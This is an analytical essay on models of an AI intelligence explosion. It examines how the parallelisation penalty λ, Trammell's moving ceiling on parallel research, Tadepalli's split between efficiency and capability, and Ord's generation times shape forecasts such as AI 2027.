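In the main scenario of AI 2027, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher think at 57 times human speed by October 2027. Byrnes asked what all those copies were supposed to be doing each day, and calculated that they would do about 1.6 million person-years of research in one month (330,000 × 57 ÷ 12), most of it apparently aimed at inventing superintelligence. If working in parallel carries no penalty, that month is equivalent to 100 people working for about 15,700 years.

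One of the forecasters replied that the figure depends on the penalty. The scenario has 3,300 times as many researchers as the team of 100, but they might be worth only 50 times as much, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.48. In that case the team would need about 240 years to do the month's work (50 × 57 ÷ 12). It would need 1,400 years if λ were 0.7 and about 120 if λ were 0.4.

All these figures apply the penalty only to the number of copies and count their speed in full. If we instead treat the copies as 19 million researchers working at human speed and apply the 0.48 exponent to that total, the month equals only 29 years of the team's work. The standard equation has a single *L*, so anyone who uses it has to decide how to count speed.

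The forecaster also pointed out that the copies would have only one month's worth of computing for experiments, however many years of thinking they did. Some would put great effort into choosing each experiment and interpreting it quickly. Others would work on more conceptual ideas because computing was scarce, and much of that work would lead nowhere. This is a reasonable answer to Byrnes's question, but it means person-years are a poor measure of progress. If the experiments depend on each other, a team with one month of computing may get little further with 240 years of thinking than with 24.

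### What forecasters have assumed about λ

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to forecast how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. Its estimate was about three years. Davidson called λ the "parallelization penalty", although a lower λ means a harsher penalty. With the model's best-guess settings and λ at 0.7, full automation came in 2040, and a reviewer found that lowering λ to 0.1 delayed it by five years. With aggressive settings, full automation came in 2027, and the same change delayed it by only two years.

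A difference of five years is surprisingly small, since with the change, fifty times as many researchers produce a 1.5-fold gain instead of a 15-fold one. This is probably because growing spending on chips also drives much of the progress in the model.

In the discussion of that review, Davidson gave two reasons to expect parallel work to be less of a problem for AI. First, a growing field has to hire weaker researchers, which explains part of the penalty for adding humans, whereas the millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first. Second, if the penalty is harsh, a company gains a great deal by running fewer, faster copies. With λ at 0.4, a tenth as many copies, each ten times as fast, would do research about four times as fast. But chips can speed up a single copy only so far, and the gain disappears once the copies are mostly waiting for experiments.

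Forethought's 2025 report, by Eth and Davidson, begins when AI can do all AI research. The number of researchers then depends on technology, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Ord sets *L* equal to computing power times *A*, which raises the exponent on *A* in the standard equation from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each improvement more than makes up for the added difficulty of finding the next one, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips.

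This happens if and only if λ/β is above 1, so a large parallel penalty doesn't prevent an explosion by itself. With λ at 0.4 and β at one third, progress still accelerates. The penalty does reduce the sudden gain when the copies are first added.

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it is growing. It concludes that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, could be strong enough to produce dramatically better systems within months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into one year.

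The AI Futures Model, which the AI 2027 forecasters published in December 2025 as a new version of their method, gives a large role to "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. It assumes that the best 0.3% of human researchers, nearly three standard deviations above the median, have 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. It also assumes that taste keeps rising exponentially beyond that level, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. A commenter doubted that anyone could know this. The forecasters replied that the full model also sets an upper limit on taste, and that a survey of 12 people fitted the exponential pattern within the human range.

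The same commenter suggested that AIs might coordinate better than people, which would reduce the parallel penalty. The forecasters agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have different penalties, but the model uses the same one for both. It also averages taste across all researchers, though the few who set a laboratory's direction may matter much more. The forecasters had planned to change this but ran out of time. Both simplifications probably make the model underestimate what a well-run group of good copies could do.

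*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard equation to several industries, where research in each helps the others. It also adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. The loops reinforce each other, so growth can become explosive even if no single loop could cause it alone. In a simple simulation that automates all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, *A* becomes infinite within six years.

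*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Trammell, estimates how much a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities increases the productivity of AI research, rather than choosing a fixed λ. A self-sustaining acceleration would require an increase of at least 15%, and a rough calculation gives about 9% for the period since companies introduced coding agents. The feedback loop therefore does not yet seem to sustain itself, but the figure has been rising. Any acceleration could also be temporary, according to the paper, because scarce human labour, data or computing might weaken the loop later.

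### Trammell's moving ceiling

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), Trammell replaces the single *L* with the smaller of two quantities:

effective research = min(research inputs, parallelisation technology)

Research inputs are the available labour and computing. Parallelisation technology is whatever lets people or AIs divide up research, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. Examples are Anthropic's software for teams of agents and an accurate factory simulator. At any moment, this technology limits how much useful research can be done, and inputs beyond that limit add nothing.

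The ceiling can rise, so the model doesn't put a fixed limit on progress. Suppose the first doubling of technology takes a year, and each doubling makes ideas twice as hard to find but improves algorithms enough for the same chips to run four times as many automated researchers. The outcome then depends on how much the ceiling rises with each doubling.

| Rise in the ceiling each time technology doubles | Length of successive doublings | Result |
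|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Explosion, as in the standard model |
| 3 times | 12 months, 8, 5.3, 3.6 … | Slower explosion |
| 2 times | 12 months, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |

These examples use invented numbers to illustrate Trammell's three cases. In the first, parallelisation technology keeps up with research inputs. In the second, it grows faster than technology as a whole but more slowly than the inputs, so more and more copies go unused, but progress still accelerates. In the third, it grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Automation may then raise the growth rate once, but doesn't keep raising it. If the ceiling less than doubled each time, growth would slow.

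Which case applies depends on how much a company gains by investing in better ways to divide research. Trammell thinks these methods have usually kept up with the number of researchers, because that number has grown fairly slowly. If so, historical data contain few examples of research running into the ceiling, and can't show how fast the ceiling would rise when research reaches it. The data can still rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, with or without a ceiling, if they show that algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown.

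Trammell expects copies of an AI model to bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling, because they should be easier to coordinate than people. A supporter of Trammell's argument expected later systems to go further, with copies that avoid duplicating work by passing complex thoughts directly to each other. That would mostly solve the coordination problem, but some experiments would still have to wait for others to finish.

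The same supporter pointed out that the ceiling applies to research, not production. Robots that build more robots can keep multiplying. The economic loop, one of those that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe, could therefore keep supplying more chips and money even after extra researchers stopped helping.

Davidson has criticised Trammell's model, but the supporter thought the valid criticisms applied to using it to predict when powerful AI will arrive, not how fast progress will be afterwards. This fits with Trammell's view that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more so far than the limit on parallel research.

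Davidson gives a more general defence of the standard equation in his reply to a commenter on the model he built with Houlden. The commenter objected that no number of ordinary researchers could do in a month what a far more intelligent one might. Davidson agreed, and expected most of the progress to come from better researchers rather than more copies. The model converts researchers' quality into an equivalent number of ordinary researchers. For example, one standard deviation of ability might be worth three times as many researchers and make progress 1.5 times as fast. The model then assumes each further standard deviation also brings a 1.5-fold gain. A genius who speeds up research tenfold would count as about 500 ordinary researchers, even if 500 ordinary researchers couldn't really replace one.

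Davidson described this as two unrealistic assumptions that would hopefully cancel out. This defence is fair if most of the "researchers" in the model represent better judgment. It does not support a forecast in which a company only runs more copies of the same AI model, which is the case Trammell's ceiling covers.

### When the number of automated researchers stays fixed

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also objects to treating the number of researchers and their quality as interchangeable. Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work AI can do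 with a given amount of computing.

If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of automated researchers, spread over more and more tasks. Once they do nearly all the work, *L* stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, and each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the last. With β at 1, if the first doubling takes a month, the next takes two months and the one after that four. Research at a company that goes from 4,000 people to 200,000 copies and stops there would speed up greatly, then slow down.

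If efficiency rises and capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do hold everything back. Tadepalli's formula for the most research that unlimited computing could produce is

research by people alone × (share of tasks only people can do)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, AI that can do 90% of tasks could raise research output at most about 370-fold. With σ at zero the maximum is tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. This ceiling comes from missing skills and not from dependent steps, so it disappears as AI learns the remaining tasks.

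An explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, which has to be above 1.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The efficiency figure compares growth of about 2.5-fold a year in efficiency with about 2.4-fold a year in research staff, so a small error in either could change the answer. The capability estimate relies on the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR found has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose to simulate.

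The model includes λ but holds it constant and doesn't estimate it separately. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training runs need. So it shows that copies have to keep multiplying for an explosion to continue, but not whether the extra copies would have anything useful to do.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

Trammell's model limits how much research can happen at once. Ord instead asks how long a company has to wait before an improved AI can help build the next one, and calls this the generation time. Developers have to design, train and test a model before it can do any research, but the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain fed back immediately.

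If generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount to *A*, however large, so *A* can't become infinite by a fixed date. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, *A* becomes infinite within six years. If every generation took at least three months, at most 24 would fit into that time.

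Explosive models therefore depend on the loop getting shorter. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but only if the time needed to make a faster chip could shrink toward zero.

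Ord thinks generation times will fall a lot and then stop falling. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines can take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the benefits of changing it would soon run out. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as automation shortened generation times, continue at a high but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

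This limit is closer to serial depth than λ is, because it counts steps that have to happen in order. If a new paradigm took 24 generations of at least three months each, a company would need at least six years, however fast its research output grew by other measures.

### No step for a new paradigm

None of these models distinguishes a change of paradigm from other technological progress. Technology is a number, *A*, that rises smoothly, so a replacement for deep learning counts the same as a hundred small efficiency gains that together raise *A* by the same amount. Forethought classes both kinds of progress as "software".

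The estimates of λ/β also come mainly from progress within settled fields. Tadepalli lists published figures of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The search for a different framework could be much harder to divide among copies, or could have much larger rewards, and neither difference would show up in these figures.

The AI 2027 forecaster who answered Byrnes leaned towards expecting "pretty large shifts" in method before superintelligence. Another participant thought that AI researchers built from language models might be superhuman only at the trial-and-error research that laboratories do now. This could explain why the scenario needs so many person-years. AI that could move to a more productive kind of research might need far fewer. The scenario's labour figures don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

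*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* comes closest to this problem. It models a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each process uses half the computing and AI makes one of them need almost none, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. According to the paper, AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. A company could then make rapid progress within deep learning for a while, but stall because nobody had improved the basic design.

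Economists have also modelled growth in the wider economy as a series of paradigms, where ideas become harder to find within each one until a new one arrives. A version for AI would need an estimate of how much sooner the next paradigm would arrive if more researchers looked for it. That estimate can't come from λ, which describes how much extra researchers speed up progress within an existing paradigm.
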